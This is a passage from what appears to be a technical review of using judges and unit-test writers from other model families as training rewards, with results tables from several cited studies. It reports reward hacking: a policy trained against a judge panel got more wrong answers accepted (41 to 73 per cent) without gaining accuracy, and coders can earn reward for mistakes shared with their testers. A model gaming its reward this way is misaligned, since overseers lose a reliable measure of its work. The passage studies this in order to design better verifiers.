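Dash and colleagues report the largest gains from a judge in another family, though for instruction following rather than code. With a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, Command R7B had made no progress on IFEval after 200 steps, scoring 73.83 per cent. With the same DeepSeek-R1 checklists but OpenAI's open models as judges, it reached 82.41 per cent with GPT-OSS-20B and 84.00 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B.

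The OpenAI models are much larger than Command R7B and follow instructions better, and Dash and colleagues attribute the gains to judge quality. The experiment did not include a strong judge from Command R7B's family or a weak one from another family, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change of family.

Both judges still marked as met about 28 per cent of the requirements that the starting model's answers had failed to meet. The policy nevertheless kept improving, to 84.20 and 85.00 per cent after 500 steps, so a cross-family judge can be useful even when it is unreliable.

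The same paper also varied who wrote the checklists, which is closer to the job of a tester because the checklist determines what the judge examines. These are the IFEval scores after 200 steps:

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B, before training | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| The actual requirements, from the dataset | 85.90 | 86.58 |

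Replacing the policy's own checklists with those of a model from another family added 7.3 points with the smaller judge and 3.0 with the larger. DeepSeek-R1 is also a far stronger model than Command R7B, so here too the gain could come from strength, family or both. The stronger judge partly made up for poor checklists. In code, a computer runs each test exactly as written, so nothing would make up for poorly chosen inputs.

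The CURE paper compares two sources of tests for choosing among programs written by OpenAI models. Wang and colleagues had each of two models write 16 programs per problem and chose the one that passed the most tests. The tests came either from the model that wrote the programs or from CURE's 4-billion-parameter tester, which they had trained from Qwen3-4B. The table averages the results over five benchmarks.

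| Coder | One program, no tests | Chosen with the coder's own tests | Chosen with CURE's tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3% | 48.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.2% | 64.4% | 66.2% |

On LiveBench, one of the five benchmarks, the cross-family tester raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 55.4 to 58.6 per cent. The gain was smaller for GPT-4.1-mini, whose own tests already helped it more. But CURE had trained this tester to write unit tests, and the OpenAI models had no such training in the experiment. The trained tester also did better than the untrained Qwen3-4B, so at least part of its advantage came from training.

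In this experiment the tests only selected among finished programs. GPT-4o-mini did not train on the results, so it could not adapt to the Qwen tester's blind spots. The comparison shows that a small specialist from another family can test programs better than the coder itself, but not that it would still do so if its tests were used as a training reward.

### Cached suites from another developer's model

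A developer can cheaply use a tester from another model family by having it write a test suite before training and caching that suite for reuse, though the tests can become outdated as the model being trained changes.

In UTRL's experiments, the Qwen3-4B coder learned less from GPT-4o's tests than from those of a briefly trained Qwen tester. That tester shared the coder's starting model, but it had learned from reference solutions and from the coder's own failures. Here specialised training helped more than a change of family, though the comparison does not show how a GPT-4o tester with the same training would have performed.

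The way a developer filters out invalid tests can also undo the benefit of using a tester from another family. Suppose the tester correctly expects 2.5 for the median of [1, 3, 2, 5]. The developer has no reference solution, so they have a strong model from the coder's family write a program and keep only the tests it passes. If that program makes the same mistake as the coder and returns the higher of the two middle numbers, the filter deletes this test and keeps the ones on odd-length lists. The remaining tests can't catch the mistake, even though a model from another family wrote them.

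### Panels of testers from several families

A developer can also combine tests from several families, so that a fault goes undetected only if every tester misses it. Suppose two testers each miss 44 per cent of the coder's mistakes, like the equally strong cross-family tester in the first table. If their misses were independent, 19 per cent of the mistakes would get past both. At a correlation of 0.3, 27 per cent would. Zhou measured correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between judges from three families, based on which wrong answers they accepted after training.

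Panels of judges did help with code before any model was trained against them. When Zhou required all three code judges to approve a program, they accepted 16 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 26 per cent for the best judge alone. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 7 per cent. Two of the three judges were Qwen models, so a panel from three families might have done better.

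The benefit almost disappeared once a policy had trained against one of the judges. In the mathematics experiment, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma accepted 55 per cent of the trained policy's wrong answers, while Llama alone accepted 57. When the panel was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent during training, and accuracy did not improve. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also rose, from 56 to 85 per cent.

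Zhou proves that a panel has this weakness under any voting rule in which an extra approval can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, because the panel must then accept any answer that all its members accept. Combining test suites has an equivalent limit. It cannot add an input that none of the testers tried, so if every family's tests omit even-length lists, the combined suite will omit them too.

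Combining suites also combines their invalid tests. If each test independently has a 90 per cent chance of being valid, a suite of five has a 59 per cent chance of containing no invalid tests, and a combined suite of ten has only a 35 per cent chance. Correct programs will therefore fail more often when a program has to pass every test to earn a reward. Checking the tests against a reference solution can remove the invalid ones and keep the wider choice of inputs.

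Without a reference solution, the testers could vote on each expected output. If three testers from different families each give the right output 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right about 90 per cent of the time. But if two of the three return the upper middle number as the median of an even-length list, the vote selects the wrong answer and the coder earns reward for making the same mistake.
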